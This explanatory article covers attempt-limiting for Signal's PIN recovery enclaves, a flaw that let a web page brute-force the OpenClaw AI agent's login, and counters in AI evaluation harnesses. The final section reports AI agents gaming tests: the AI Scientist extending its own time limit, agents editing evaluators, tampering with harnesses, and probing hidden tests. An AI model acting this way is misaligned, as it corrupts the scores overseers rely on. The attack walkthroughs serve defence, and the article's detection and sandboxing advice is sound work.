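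Another option is to store the latest value on other machines. In ROTE (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017), an enclave sends a new counter value to enclaves on several other machines and waits for them to confirm it before saving its state. When it restarts, it retrieves the latest value from them and rejects any saved file with a lower number. To pass off an old file, an attacker would have to roll back many of the other machines too. ROLLBACCINE (Chu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a whole disk. It copies the disk's writes to backup machines and restores any missing writes after a crash, so existing programs need no changes.

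Signal chose to keep the counts and the secrets only in the enclave's encrypted memory, never on disk. That leaves no saved file for anyone to restore, but a power cut erases both.

### How extra copies could multiply the guesses

To survive power cuts, Signal keeps the same data on several machines, and this creates an opportunity for cloning. Suppose each copy allows g guesses, and the operator cuts m copies off from one another so that none receives news of guesses made at the others. He then gets

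m × g

guesses in total. Lund's example is an operator who starts 1,000 copies with ten guesses each. That makes 10,000 guesses, exactly enough for every four-digit PIN.

Each copy in this attack is a genuine enclave running the right program, so attestation would not reveal anything wrong. Briongos and colleagues found this weakness in 14 of 72 SGX designs.

Lund first considers making the main machine wait until every copy has confirmed each guess. One broken machine would then stop the whole service. Signal could let the operator tell the other machines to ignore a missing one, but the operator could then falsely report a working machine as missing and use it for more guesses.

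Signal instead used Raft, an existing *consensus protocol*, a set of rules for keeping several machines in agreement about a sequence of events. The machines elect a leader, which adds each request to a numbered log and sends it to the others. A request takes effect only after a majority of the machines have recorded it. If an operator splits seven machines into groups of four and three, only the group of four can process guesses, and a machine on its own can't process any.

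### Rolling back memory

Memory is harder to roll back than a disk, but someone with physical access to the machine can do it by fitting an *interposer* between the processor and the memory modules. This device can record the encrypted contents of part of the memory and restore them later.

Connell and colleagues found that ordinary Raft, which SVR1 used, would allow unlimited guesses to an attacker who could roll back the memory of the leader alone. The attacker makes a guess, restores the leader's memory to the moment before it, and guesses again. The leader gives the second guess the same place in the log as the first. The other machines replace the first guess with the second without comparing their contents, so the two guesses together raise the count by only one.

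Signal's later versions use a modified Raft in which each log entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint that depends on the entry's contents and on every earlier entry. The other machines reject any entry from the leader that doesn't fit this chain of hashes.

An attacker could still roll back one machine and then force an election. In a cluster of seven machines, four make a majority. Suppose machines 1 to 4 record a guess, and the attacker rolls back machine 4 and disconnects the first three. Machines 4 to 7 have no record of the guess, and together they can elect a new leader. Signal therefore requires more than a majority. With m machines, of which an attacker might roll back up to s, the number that have to agree is

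⌊(m + s)/2⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Signal planned its production clusters with m = 7 and s = 2, which gives five. Any two groups of five machines out of seven have at least three in common, so an attacker who rolls back two of those three still leaves one with a record of the guess. In exchange, the cluster stops working if three machines fail, whereas ordinary Raft would continue with the remaining four.

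The modified protocol also adds a round of messages before a guess takes effect. In the first round the machines record the guess, and in the second they mark it as one they will not delete. Connell and colleagues prove that, with these changes, an attacker who rolls back no more than s machines can't replace an entry that has taken effect.

The counts are in a table separate from the log, so an attacker might try to restore an old copy of just the memory that holds one user's count. Each machine guards against this with a Merkle tree, in which the top hash depends on every row of the table and on the latest log entry. An old row no longer matches the top hash, so the attacker would have to restore the log as well.

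This last defence had a gap when the paper came out. The code assumed that an attacker could restore memory only in whole pages, but Intel's and AMD's current enclaves encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks. An attacker with an interposer could replay single blocks and, in principle, change a value after the program checks it but before the program uses it. Connell and colleagues propose restarting the calculation whenever anything interrupts it, which they estimate would add at most 37 milliseconds. They had a way to do this on Intel's and AMD's hardware but not on Amazon's.

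### Splitting the secret across three kinds of hardware

The PIN limit still depends on SGX keeping its memory secret. Anyone who could read the memory of an SVR1 enclave would have auth_key and c2 for every user. They could then test PINs against auth_key on their own computers, where no counter would limit their guesses.

SVR3, the design in the 2024 paper, uses three clusters on hardware from different makers: Intel's SGX in Microsoft's cloud, AMD's SEV-SNP in Google's, and Amazon's Nitro in Amazon's. A phone needs an answer from all three to recover the secret. Giving each cluster a copy of auth_key would have been useless, because anyone who broke into one cluster could have used its copy to find the PIN and then passed the check at the other two.

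SVR3 avoids this with an *oblivious pseudorandom function*, which two parties compute together. Each cluster holds a different random key for each user. The phone disguises the PIN before sending it, the cluster applies its key to the disguised value, and the phone removes the disguise from the answer. The result is a random-looking number that depends on both the PIN and the cluster's key. The cluster can't work out the PIN or the final number from what it receives. The phone then reconstructs the secret from the three numbers it has obtained, one per cluster.

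Each cluster limits how many times it will do this calculation for a user. In general, if there are n clusters, each allows u calculations, and a guess needs answers from t + 1 of them, then an attacker can make at most

⌊nu/(t + 1)⌋

guesses. The reason is that the clusters will perform nu calculations altogether and each guess uses t + 1 of them. Signal has n = 3 and t = 2, so the result is simply u.

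The limit would be weaker if any two clusters were enough to recover a key. With ten calculations allowed per cluster, an attacker could spread his guesses over different pairs of clusters and make 15, even with all three counters working. If he had stolen one cluster's keys, he could do its share of each guess himself and would need an answer from only one of the other two, so he could make 20. When a guess needs all three clusters, he gets only ten even if he has broken two of them, because every guess still uses up a calculation at the third. The drawback is that nobody can recover a key while any cluster is down.

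### One recovery attempt, step by step

When someone with a new phone tries to recover his secret through SVR3, the following happens:

1. He enters the code that Signal's authentication server has sent to his phone number, and the phone receives a token to present to the clusters.
2. The phone connects to one machine in each cluster and uses remote attestation to check its program and settings, including the value of s. If these differ from the ones built into the app, the phone disconnects.
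3. He types his PIN, and the phone sends a disguised version of it to each cluster.
4. In each cluster, the leader adds the request to the log. It waits until five of the seven machines have recorded it and then marked it as permanent.
5. The machines look up the user's count. If it is below the maximum, they add one and apply the user's key to the disguised PIN. If it has already reached the maximum, they erase the key and set the count to the highest number it can hold.
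6. The phone combines the three answers. If the PIN was right, it now has the secret.

Each guess therefore raises three counts, one in each cluster, and each cluster raises its count before sending its answer. An attacker who contacts only one or two clusters uses up calculations there without learning whether his guess was right.

Someone who guesses a wrong PIN learns only that it was wrong. Signal's clusters can't distinguish a right PIN from a wrong one, so they count both against the limit. Apple's lockbox, by contrast, resets its counter to zero when someone enters the right passcode. With Signal, the phone has to store a fresh backup to get a new allowance of guesses. The advantage is that someone who breaks into an enclave doesn't learn the PIN, which the user may also have chosen for other services.

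A machine that restarts comes back with empty memory, so it can't restore an old count. Signal replaces it with a new machine. Before the new machine joins the cluster, an existing member checks through attestation that it runs the same program. The existing member then sends it the current data over an encrypted connection. If a security update requires a reboot, Signal has to replace the whole cluster this way, adding updated machines one at a time and then shutting down the old ones.

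If too many machines fail at once, the data is lost. Signal accepts this risk, writing in the notes to its published code that it will "happily discard every secret" rather than leak one. Most users would lose nothing, because the app keeps a copy of the secret on the phone and can back it up again. People whose phones broke at about the same time as the cluster would lose their data. People who forget their PIN can't recover their data either, so the app asks users to re-enter it from time to time.

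Signal can't use a software update to get at the data either, because machines running a new version of the program can't receive data from machines running the old one. Each user's phone has to move its own secret across. A new version of the app takes about 90 days to reach everyone, so Signal runs both systems during that time.

### What it costs

Connell and colleagues found that a phone took an average of 365 milliseconds to store a key using all three clusters. About 69% of that time was spent waiting for the servers to respond and 30% on attestation. They report that recovering a key takes almost exactly as long.

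The test system had 15 machines for ten million users and cost $2,110 a month, or a quarter of a cent per user per year. The estimate for the full system, with 21 larger machines and more than 500 million users, was $37,663 a month, or less than a tenth of a cent per user per year. These figures cover computing and some data traffic but not the engineers needed to maintain three different kinds of hardware, and those engineers may well cost more than the machines.

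### Did three kinds of hardware answer the critics?

In 2020 Green and the security researcher Wladimir Palant objected that the first version relied too heavily on SGX. With a four-digit PIN, the user's data was only as safe as Intel's enclaves, and researchers had already broken the enclaves several times. The best known of these attacks, Foreshadow, extracted keys from SGX in 2018 by exploiting the way processors run instructions ahead of time.

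Signal had anticipated some of this. According to Lund, its attestation checks fail if the operator falls behind on Intel's security updates, and Signal added instructions throughout the enclave's program that stop the processor from running ahead, which makes the program much slower. These measures help against known attacks and new ones of the same type, but not against a different kind of flaw in the chip.

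Connell and colleagues largely concede the objection. They write that breaking one type of secure hardware would expose many users' keys and would be catastrophic for a popular service. SVR3 is a good answer to the objection, because an attacker would have to break Intel's, AMD's and Amazon's enclaves and then guess each user's PIN. Guessing a four-digit PIN would be trivial, but a long passphrase would still protect its owner.

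But the three break-ins don't have to happen at the same time. An attacker who stole the keys from one cluster in January could keep them until he broke into the next in June. In the conference version of their paper, Connell and colleagues assume that nobody will break into all three clusters at once. In the longer version, they correct this to assume that nobody will break into all three between two changes of the user's keys. At the time, changing the keys required the user to type his PIN again, so for many people the gap between changes could have been long.

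The design also relies on the app, which Signal writes, and a malicious version could send the user's PIN to Signal. Signal publishes the app's code so that outsiders can inspect it. Anderson's 1972 requirement that people be able to examine the whole mechanism therefore extends to a large messaging app that Signal updates frequently.

Signal no longer appears to use SVR3. Its *libsignal* library, which the apps use to communicate with the servers, gained support for production SVR3 enclaves in version 0.49.0, according to Signal's *Releases* page from mid-2024. Later release notes, reproduced in openSUSE's *File libsignal.changes of Package libsignal* (2026), show that in January 2025 Signal removed SVR3 from the parts of the library that the apps call, and that by April it had removed SVR3 completely. The notes don't include a reason. They also list a February 2026 update to the production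 enclave for SVR2.

SVR2, an intermediate version, uses the modified Raft but runs on SGX alone, so it resists cloning and rollback better than SVR1 but still has the weakness that Green and Palant criticised in 2020. Connell and colleagues wrote that Signal had deployed part of SVR3 to millions of users and that the full system was still to come. Their cost figures suggest that server prices weren't the obstacle to full deployment.

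### The physical attacks of 2025

The return to a single type of hardware matters more because of attacks published in 2025. WireTap and Battering RAM both used cheap interposers against SGX on servers, and Battering RAM also worked against AMD's SEV-SNP. A third, TEE.fail, extended the method to machines with newer DDR5 memory.

These attacks exploit a choice Intel made when it enlarged SGX. The original version protected a small area of memory and could detect when somebody replayed old contents. Current server processors can protect hundreds of gigabytes, which lets SVR2 keep all its users in one cluster, but Intel does not promise that this memory will withstand physical tampering.

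SVR2's rule of five machines out of seven helps against an attacker who rolls back memory, since he would have to tamper with at least three machines. It doesn't help much against someone who steals keys. WireTap recovered the key that an SGX machine uses to sign attestation statements. An attacker who tampered with just one machine to get such a key could in principle present an ordinary program as a genuine Signal enclave. If the cluster accepted it as a new member, an existing machine would send it every user's secret and count, and the attacker could then guess PINs without limit.

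Fitting an interposer requires physical access to a suitable server, so a remote hacker is unlikely to do it. But Signal's design is supposed to limit its cloud provider too, and the provider's technicians have that access. A government might also order the provider to cooperate. Under SVR3, the same attack on SGX would have given the attacker only one of the three keys needed for each user.

Someone who defeated the PIN limit could learn who a user's contacts are and which groups he belongs to, but he couldn't read the messages in Signal's newer backups, which don't depend on the PIN. *Introducing Signal Secure Backups* (jimio, 2025) explains that these backups use a separate 64-character key, which the phone generates and never sends to Signal. A random key of that length needs no attempt counter because it is too long to guess. But the user has to store the key himself, and if he loses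 it, Signal can't help him.

### WhatsApp's vault

WhatsApp also lets people recover a backup key with a password, and that key does protect their message history. It keeps the attempt count in *hardware security modules* (HSMs), dedicated devices for storing keys that are built to resist physical tampering. Apple uses HSMs to protect iCloud data, and Google uses secure microcontrollers for Android backups.

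WhatsApp's system, which Connell and colleagues compare with their own, runs ordinary Raft on HSMs in several locations, without the changes Signal made to withstand memory rollback. Attaching an interposer is probably much harder inside an HSM than inside a rented server, so WhatsApp may need those changes less. But if an attacker rolled back the leader, the attack on ordinary Raft that Connell and colleagues describe should apply.

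WhatsApp also stores its database outside the protected hardware, in encrypted form. This is cheaper than keeping it all in protected memory, but it makes the encryption key a single point of failure. Like SVR2, WhatsApp relies on one type of hardware for all its users.

*Security Analysis of the WhatsApp End-to-End Encrypted Backup Protocol* (Davies, Faller and colleagues, 2023), a formal study, confirmed that the protocol strongly protects people's passwords and chat histories. But it also found that an attacker who controlled the server could, in certain conditions, make more password guesses than earlier analysis had suggested.

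## A personal AI agent whose login limiter ignored local connections

Signal's counters have to withstand an operator who can restore or duplicate a server's memory. The login limiter in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, failed against a much weaker attacker. It didn't count guesses from the user's own computer, and a web page open in the user's browser could send guesses from there.

OpenClaw runs on its user's computer and can send messages, manage a calendar and run commands. Its central program, the gateway, takes instructions from tools such as a command-line program, a phone app and a browser dashboard. Each tool must send either a password the user chose or a token, which is a long random string. Anyone who gets past this login controls the agent, so the gated resource is everything the agent can read or do. The limited party is anyone who submits passwords to the gateway. The gateway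 counts failed logins in its own memory and uses the sender's network address as the limit key.

By default, the gateway accepts only *loopback* connections, which programs on the same machine make to each other through the address 127.0.0.1 (localhost), so a stranger on the internet can't connect to it directly.

### How a web page could guess the password

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), published by a security company in February, describes the attack as follows:

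1. The user visits a website that the attacker runs or has broken into.
2. A script on the page opens a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open, to the gateway. Browsers restrict many requests from one site to another, but they allow this kind of connection, even to the user's own machine.
3. The script tries one password after another. Because the connection is local, the gateway doesn't count, slow down or log the failures.
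4. Once it has the right password, the script registers as a trusted device. The user normally has to approve each new device, but the gateway approves local ones automatically.
5. The attacker can now instruct the agent, read its logs and settings, and run commands on any connected device.

The company's researchers carried out the whole attack from a browser and reached hundreds of guesses a second. The user saw no sign of it. Failed attempts were not logged, so an owner who checked later would find no record of them.

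The project's advisory for the flaw, CVE-2026-32025, appears in OSV's public database of software vulnerabilities as *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) and lists a further fault. The gateway checked which website a browser connection came from only for some kinds of client, such as the dashboard. Each client stated its own kind when it connected, so the script could avoid the check by claiming to be a kind that the gateway didn't check.

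According to the advisory, the attack worked only if the owner had chosen password login with a guessable password. OpenClaw's setup wizard generates a token by default, and nobody can guess a long random token at hundreds of tries a second. Oasis Security's opening claim that any website could take over a developer's agent is therefore too broad, though visiting one malicious page was enough if the owner had a weak password. Severity ratings also differ in the database entry, which lists a score of 7.5 out of 10 (high) under one version of the standard scoring system and 5.7 (medium) under the next.

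### Why a local address proves so little

A loopback address shows that the program at the other end runs on the same machine, but not who decided what that program would send. A browser runs scripts from every site its user visits, so a stranger may control what it sends over a local connection. The limiter's design treated where a connection came from as proof of who was behind it.

OpenClaw had made the same mistake elsewhere. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) concerns a webhook, an address where another service delivers messages to the agent. The webhook's code accepted any loopback request without a password. Many owners put a *reverse proxy*, a program that receives outside connections and passes them on, in front of the gateway. If the proxy ran on the same machine, every request it passed on came from 127.0.0.1, a loopback address, so strangers on the internet could skip the password.

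Five days before Oasis Security published its findings, OpenClaw's developers had also stated the right principle in GitHub's *GHSA-pfv7-rr5m-qmv6* (2026), which describes a fix to a browser-extension feature. The advisory recommends keeping loopback checks as an additional defence but not using them as authentication. The developers had not yet applied this principle to the limiter.

Many owners had no limiter, so their gateways did not limit guesses from any address and the exemption made no difference. When buerbaumer and Steinberger added the limiter in *feat(gateway): add auth rate-limiting & brute-force protection (#15035)*, the gateway created it only if the owner had put it in the settings.

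### How long a list of common passwords lasts

If the script tries 300 passwords a second, a rate consistent with the test, it can get through a list of 10,000 common passwords in about 33 seconds. It could try 180,000 in ten minutes.

The limiter's documented settings allow ten failures in 60 seconds and then lock the address out for five minutes. If these settings had applied to the script, it could have made ten guesses, waited five minutes, and made ten more. At that pace, the list would have taken 1,000 rounds with 999 waits, or about three and a half days.

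A patient attacker who has read the code can do better by never triggering the lockout. The limiter counts only failures within the last 60 seconds, so the attacker can make nine guesses a minute indefinitely and finish the list in about eighteen and a half hours. The 60-second window, rather than the lockout, therefore limits how fast this attacker can guess.

Either way, the limit would have helped greatly against an attack from a web page, which lasts only as long as the page stays open. During a ten-minute visit, the script could have tried about 90 passwords instead of 180,000. Someone whose password was among the 90 most common would still have lost control of the agent.

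### What the fix changed

OpenClaw's developers released a fix in version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of receiving the report. The fix relies on the Origin header, which browsers add to a WebSocket request to identify the website whose script made the request. A script can't change this header.

OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): harden browser websocket auth chain* contains the new code, which makes three changes:

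- The gateway checks the Origin header on every direct browser connection, whatever kind of client the script claims to be. One of the accompanying tests submits the correct token from an unapproved website and confirms that the gateway still refuses it.
- A separate limiter counts failures on all browser connections, including local ones, even if the owner has never configured a limit.
- The gateway no longer approves local devices silently when they connect through a browser, except for its own dashboard and web chat.

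The Origin check is the main defence, since it prevents an outside page from testing passwords at all. The new limiter is a second defence against pages that pass the check, such as one served by another program on the same machine.

The first version of the Origin check skipped requests with headers added by a proxy. OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) reports that this was a flaw when the gateway relied on a proxy to identify the user, because the check was then the only barrier between an outside website and a logged-in session. Since version 2026.3.11, the gateway has applied the check whether or not such headers are present, as complete mediation requires.

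### Which local connections are still exempt

Programs that connect over loopback without an Origin header are still exempt by default, according to *Rate limiting*, OpenClaw's current documentation. These include the command-line program and any other non-browser program on the machine. The owner can end the exemption by changing the exemptLoopback setting. The documentation also mentions a delay after failed loopback attempts but doesn't give its length. Webhook logins have a separate limit that also covers local connections.

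OpenClaw's *Configuration* shows that the gateway also still approves new devices on the same machine automatically unless the owner turns this off.

The remaining exemption probably adds little risk from malicious software running with the owner's full rights, because that software may be able to read the password or token from the gateway's settings. The exemption matters more for a program with fewer rights, such as one run by another user of a shared computer. That program could guess as fast as the gateway answers, subject to any added delay.

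Remote guessers can also get the exemption. Some owners reach their gateway through a simple forwarder, which passes on raw connections and adds no headers. The gateway can't distinguish these connections from local ones, and the documentation warns owners not to use a forwarder on the same machine as a security boundary.

Turning off the exemption doesn't produce a strict limit either. All local programs that send no Origin header then share the address 127.0.0.1, and a successful login normally clears the failures recorded for an address. If the owner's command-line program logs in every few minutes, it may keep clearing the failures another program has built up. The gateway keeps the counts only in memory, so they also disappear whenever its process is replaced. A web page can't force a replacement before it logs in, but a local program with enough rights could.

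### Lockout as a way to deny service

Buerbaumer and Steinberger exempted loopback connections so that the owner's command-line sessions could never be locked out. If every local connection counted towards one limit, a tool that kept retrying an outdated password would soon lock out every other tool on the machine. A malicious web page could do the same on purpose by sending ten wrong passwords every five minutes.

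The first version of the fix created a smaller form of this problem. It counted all failures from local browser connections under a single placeholder address, so one local page could lock out the owner's dashboard. The gateway now keeps a separate count for each website named in an Origin header. This would be a weak limit key by itself, because anyone who owns a domain can create any number of subdomains, but the Origin check should reject outside websites before they can exploit that.

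Standards for ordinary login systems address the same danger. CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, which reproduces a US government requirement on failed logins, says most automatic lockouts are temporary because they could cause denial of service. *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, from the web security foundation OWASP, asks developers to verify that their defences work against lockout attacks as well as guessing, and that nobody can make more than 100 failed attempts an hour on one account. OpenClaw's settings allow about 540 failed attempts an hour from a single address if the guesser stays below the lockout threshold.

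### Charging failures to the account, the address or both

A per-account limit caps the total number of guesses at an account's password from all sources. But it lets anyone who can reach the login page lock out the owner, and it does little against someone who tries one common password on many accounts. OpenClaw's gateway has a single shared password, so an account limit there would count attempts by all of the owner's tools and all attackers together.

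A limit per network address locks out an attacker while leaving the owner free to log in from elsewhere, but an attacker may have many addresses. If the owner exposes the gateway to the internet, an attacker with 1,000 addresses can try all 10,000 common passwords, ten from each address, before the lockouts stop him.

An attacker may not even need a second address. OSV's *GHSA-5847-rm3g-23mw* (2026) describes how OpenClaw's webhook limiter treated two ways of writing the same address, 1.2.3.4 and ::ffff:1.2.3.4, as different senders. By using both, he could make 40 guesses a minute instead of 20. The fix was to convert every address to one standard form before counting.

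Addresses are also unreliable behind a proxy. The gateway receives every connection from the proxy's address, so if it counted failures against that address, one attacker could lock out everyone. Proxies therefore usually add a header called X-Forwarded-For, which lists the addresses a request has come through. But a sender can also write this header. If the gateway relied on it, an attacker could give a new address with each guess and never reach the limit, or give the owner's address and lock the owner out.

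OpenClaw's gateway accepts the header only from proxies that the owner has listed as trusted. It reads the header's addresses from right to left and uses the first that is neither a loopback address nor a trusted proxy. It starts from the right because each proxy normally adds the sender's address at that end, so anything the sender invented is further left. If a local request carries such headers but the owner hasn't listed its proxy, the gateway refuses gateway logins before checking the password. This may inconvenience an owner with an unfinished setup, but it's a sound fail-safe default.

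Even a correct address can belong to many people, because the devices in an office or at a conference usually share one public address. OpenClaw separately limits each address to 128 unfinished connections, which its developers set high enough for 100 people at one venue to connect at once. The limit on failed passwords isn't adjusted for shared addresses, so ten failures by one person lock out everyone else at the venue who needs to log in.

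A service can keep both kinds of count and refuse an attempt when either runs out. If it permits a failures per address and L per account, someone with N addresses gets at most the smaller of

N × a and L

guesses at one account. With ten per address, 100 per account and 1,000 addresses, he gets 100 guesses instead of 10,000. He can still use up those 100 to lock out the owner, but he now needs ten addresses to do it.

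None of this would have solved the problem with the web page. The page's script sent its guesses from the owner's machine, so a limit on the address or a combined limit would have treated the script and the owner's tools alike. The gateway had to use the Origin header to distinguish them.

### The NIST throttling rule

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, require a service to disable an authenticator, such as a password, after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts to use it on one account. The owner must then link it to the account again before using it. NIST chose 100 as a compromise between the chance of a correct guess and the number of people who would need to recover their accounts.

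The rule counts consecutive failures, and NIST recommends resetting the count when the owner logs in successfully. An attacker who stops before 100 failures can therefore start again after the owner's next login.

If OpenClaw had followed this rule, the script would have used up its 100 guesses in under a second and failed unless one of them was the password. But any website the owner visited could have disabled his password just as quickly. An owner at the machine could presumably have set a new one easily, but someone using the agent from his phone would have been locked out.

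NIST lists three optional ways to avoid locking out the real user, and they differ in how well they fit this case:

- The service can require a test that distinguishes people from bots before each login. The gateway's legitimate clients include programs that log in without a person present, so this could work only for its browser pages.
- It can impose growing waits, from 30 seconds up to an hour, as failures approach the maximum. This would have stopped the rapid guessing, but the owner's tools would have had to wait as well unless the gateway counted them separately.
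- It can look for unusual behaviour, using signs such as network address, location, timing and browser details. The address and location would have looked normal, because the guesses came from the owner's browser. The timing would have given the script away, and so would the Origin header.

NIST's rules on choosing passwords would have helped too. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* sets a minimum of 15 characters when a password is the only thing protecting an account. Services must also reject passwords on a list of common or compromised ones. That list should cover the guesses an attacker is likely to make before reaching the attempt limit, and NIST sees little benefit in making it much longer. This reasoning depends on the limit, because a list that covers the first 100 guesses is easy to compile but would have to be far longer against a script that can make 180,000 guesses in ten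 minutes.

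## AI agents tested on the machine that counts and scores their attempts

In August 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI described the AI Scientist, a program that used language models to design and run machine-learning experiments. Sakana gave each experiment a time limit. When some experiments ran over, the program edited its own code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Sakana advised users to run the program in a *sandbox*, which restricts an agent's access to the rest of the computer but doesn't protect a time limit kept inside it.

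OpenClaw's login limit protected an agent from strangers, but when researchers test an agent, the agent is the limited party. A program called a *harness* runs the agent, passes on its tool calls, and records or scores its work. The harness may limit how long the agent works, how often it calls its model, or how many times it submits work for scoring. The gated resource is a score or more computing time, and the limit key is usually the test run. If the harness keeps its count in a file in the agent's working folder, an agent with a command line can change it.

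### Four levels of protection for a score

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents tamper with their scores and how well different protections work. In each run, an agent received a folder containing a training program, an evaluation program and data, with instructions to improve the trained model's score. The agent proposed edits, and the test software applied them, ran both programs and logged which files each program opened.

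The three tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying small images, and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The agents ran on two small language models, TinyLlama and a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, both about two years old at the time.

An agent could cheat by *tampering*, which means changing the evaluation program so that it reports a false score, or by *leakage*, which means letting the training program read the test data. Atinafu and Cohen compared four arrangements, which they call trust regimes:

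- **Evaluator editable.** The agent could change the evaluation program, and the training program could read the test data.
- **Evaluator fixed.** The agent could still edit its own copy of the evaluation program, but the test software computed the score with a clean copy from outside the folder. The test data remained readable.
- **Test data denied.** The training program could not open the test data, but the agent could edit the evaluator.
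- **Both protected.** This combined the fixed evaluator with the block on test data.

| Regime | Scripted attack: tampering succeeded | Scripted attack: leakage succeeded | Ordinary agents: tampering succeeded | Added running time, ordinary agents (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator editable | 100% | 100% | 50% | baseline |
| Evaluator fixed | 0% | 100% | 0% | about 25–31% |
| Test data denied | 100% | 0% | 50% | a few percent |
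| Both protected | 0% | 0% | 0% | about 25–31% |

The scripted attack, a fixed program, tried both forms of cheating in every run, and each protection stopped only one of them. The ordinary agents were prompted to improve the score, with no suggestion to cheat. They edited the evaluator in half the runs but never read the test data during training.

The zeros for tampering are unsurprising, since editing one copy of a program can't change the result of another. The 50% is more informative but harder to interpret. Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the evaluator as attempted tampering, which could include an innocent repair. Many of the edits did inflate scores, since reported scores rose well above the trusted ones when agents could edit the evaluator. The figure also pools two kinds of agent, so each may have edited the evaluator half the time, or one may always have done so and the other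 never.

The extra running time came mostly from repeated checking. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, protecting both the evaluator and the data added only about 2% to the running time. Ordinary agents triggered more evaluations, and each one needed a trusted check.

More capable models don't necessarily cheat this often. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks that contained shortcuts. The share of runs in which a model used an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

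These experiments concern scores, not attempt counts. But an agent could edit a count in the same folder just as easily, and one told to maximise its score would benefit from extra attempts.

### Cheating that starts partway through

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, September 2026) examined records of agents working on longer tasks and found *reward hacking* in 314 of 456 runs. In reward hacking, an agent raises its score, or tries to, by exploiting the test instead of doing the task.

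That 69% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat. Zheng and colleagues started with more than 31,000 public runs from three benchmarks and kept only runs with complete records, including the task files, the agent's actions and the scorer's output. The final set of 456 runs includes some in which testers had deliberately elicited exploits, and 383 come from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3. Three people reviewed each run.

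The median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through a run, after the agent had done legitimate work, and the median first success came at 76%. A harness that inspects its files only at the start would miss cheating this late. Checking the final answer may not help either, because a correct answer doesn't show how the agent got it.

In one example, an agent had to prove a theorem, and the scorer ran in a separate environment that the agent couldn't change. The agent's submission contained a setting that switched off part of the proof check, and the scorer accepted it. In another, the agent found the answers in a public copy of the task and submitted a result derived from them, which passed every test.

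The risk is greater when the agent's job is to rewrite its own harness, because the counter and scorer may be part of what it is supposed to edit. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, used a language model to review published runs of five such systems. It flagged tampering in 18% to 85% of iterations, depending on the system. In the paper's opening example, two lines in a set of mostly useful edits replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score. The reviewing model was wrong about one time in ten on a test with planted examples, so the rates are rough. Later versions of an agent can inherit a tampered harness, so one edit may affect many results.

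### Finding cheating in the logs

Evaluators can look for cheating after a run. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a tool that uses language models to read the transcripts of its past agent tests. People then checked each case where cheating seemed to have succeeded.

In November 2025, CAISI reported four cases in which an agent had solved a Cybench challenge with answers from the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a secret string. CAISI also found that in five of 498 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed the tests without properly fixing the fault.

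Failed attempts were much more common. Every model in the Cybench review tried to guess the secret string on at least one challenge, and no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, several models edited the tests on one or two tasks each, and o4-mini made the most such edits, with eight. The edits did not affect the scores because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading.

CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases. The logs also came from tests CAISI ran for other purposes, and the models and number of runs varied between tests, so the counts can't be used to rank the models.

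CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends combining the judgements of several reviewing models and giving them the intended solution. Without that solution, the models often flagged unusual but legitimate methods as cheating. CAISI also found it useful to start with reviewers that flag too much, because people can discard false alarms but can't check cases the reviewers missed.

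A transcript records the agent's commands and their output, but not necessarily which files the scorer read or where the final score came from. Zheng and colleagues' system collects this information from the machine that runs the test. It reached a verdict in 126 of 144 cases and was right in 96% of those. A language model given only the task, the transcript and the outcome was right 36% of the time.

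CAISI's reviews may be more reliable than that comparison suggests. Zheng and colleagues chose tasks that needed evidence from the run itself, while CAISI gave its reviewers the intended solutions and had people check the successes.

### Moving the counter outside the sandbox

A harness can protect an attempt counter by keeping the count and the scorer where the agent's commands can't reach them. The agent then has to ask another program, here called the scoring service, for each attempt:

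1. The agent gets a request number from the service, which costs nothing, and submits its work under that number. It has no command for setting the count.
2. The service makes a fixed copy of the work, so that the agent can't change it during scoring.
3. In a single step, the service checks that the run has attempts left and adds one to the count. It saves the new count before scoring starts.
4. It runs a clean copy of the scorer in a fresh environment. The agent's sandbox never contains the hidden test data.
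5. It saves the result and returns only the permitted feedback, which may be a score, a pass or fail, or nothing until the run ends.

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses much of this design. In this benchmark, one agent repeatedly edits another's harness to improve it. The scorers and the evaluation count stay on the host machine, outside the editing agent's sandbox, and each evaluation uses a fixed copy of the edited harness.

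If the scorer crashes or runs out of time, the service should record a failure, as Thaman's benchmark does. Zheng and colleagues found scorers that could record an error as a pass. Moving such a scorer to another machine doesn't fix this, because the fault is in how it handles errors.

Scorers often have to run code that the agent wrote. Zheng and colleagues describe a recurring weakness in which opening the agent's submission lets its code run inside the scorer. It is safer to run the submitted code in one environment and compare its output with the answers in another, with neither environment able to change the count.

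The service also has to control what it sends back. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. Error messages and logs can carry such information even when the score is a single number, so the service should withhold them or send only messages from a fixed set. Each correct score also reveals a little about the test data, which is one reason to limit attempts.

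A program outside the sandbox should also keep the time and shut the sandbox down when time runs out. An agent then gains nothing by editing its experiment's code to extend its time limit, as the AI Scientist did.

### One attempt through a crash, a retry, a restore and a sub-agent

Suppose a run allows 20 attempts, and the agent has used 17 when it submits its work again. The service raises the count to 18, saves the new count with a copy of the work, and starts the scorer. Then the machine loses power.

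When the service restarts, attempt 18 has been charged but has no result. The service scores the saved copy again under the same number, so the count stays at 18. The agent gains no advantage because it never saw a result from the first try.

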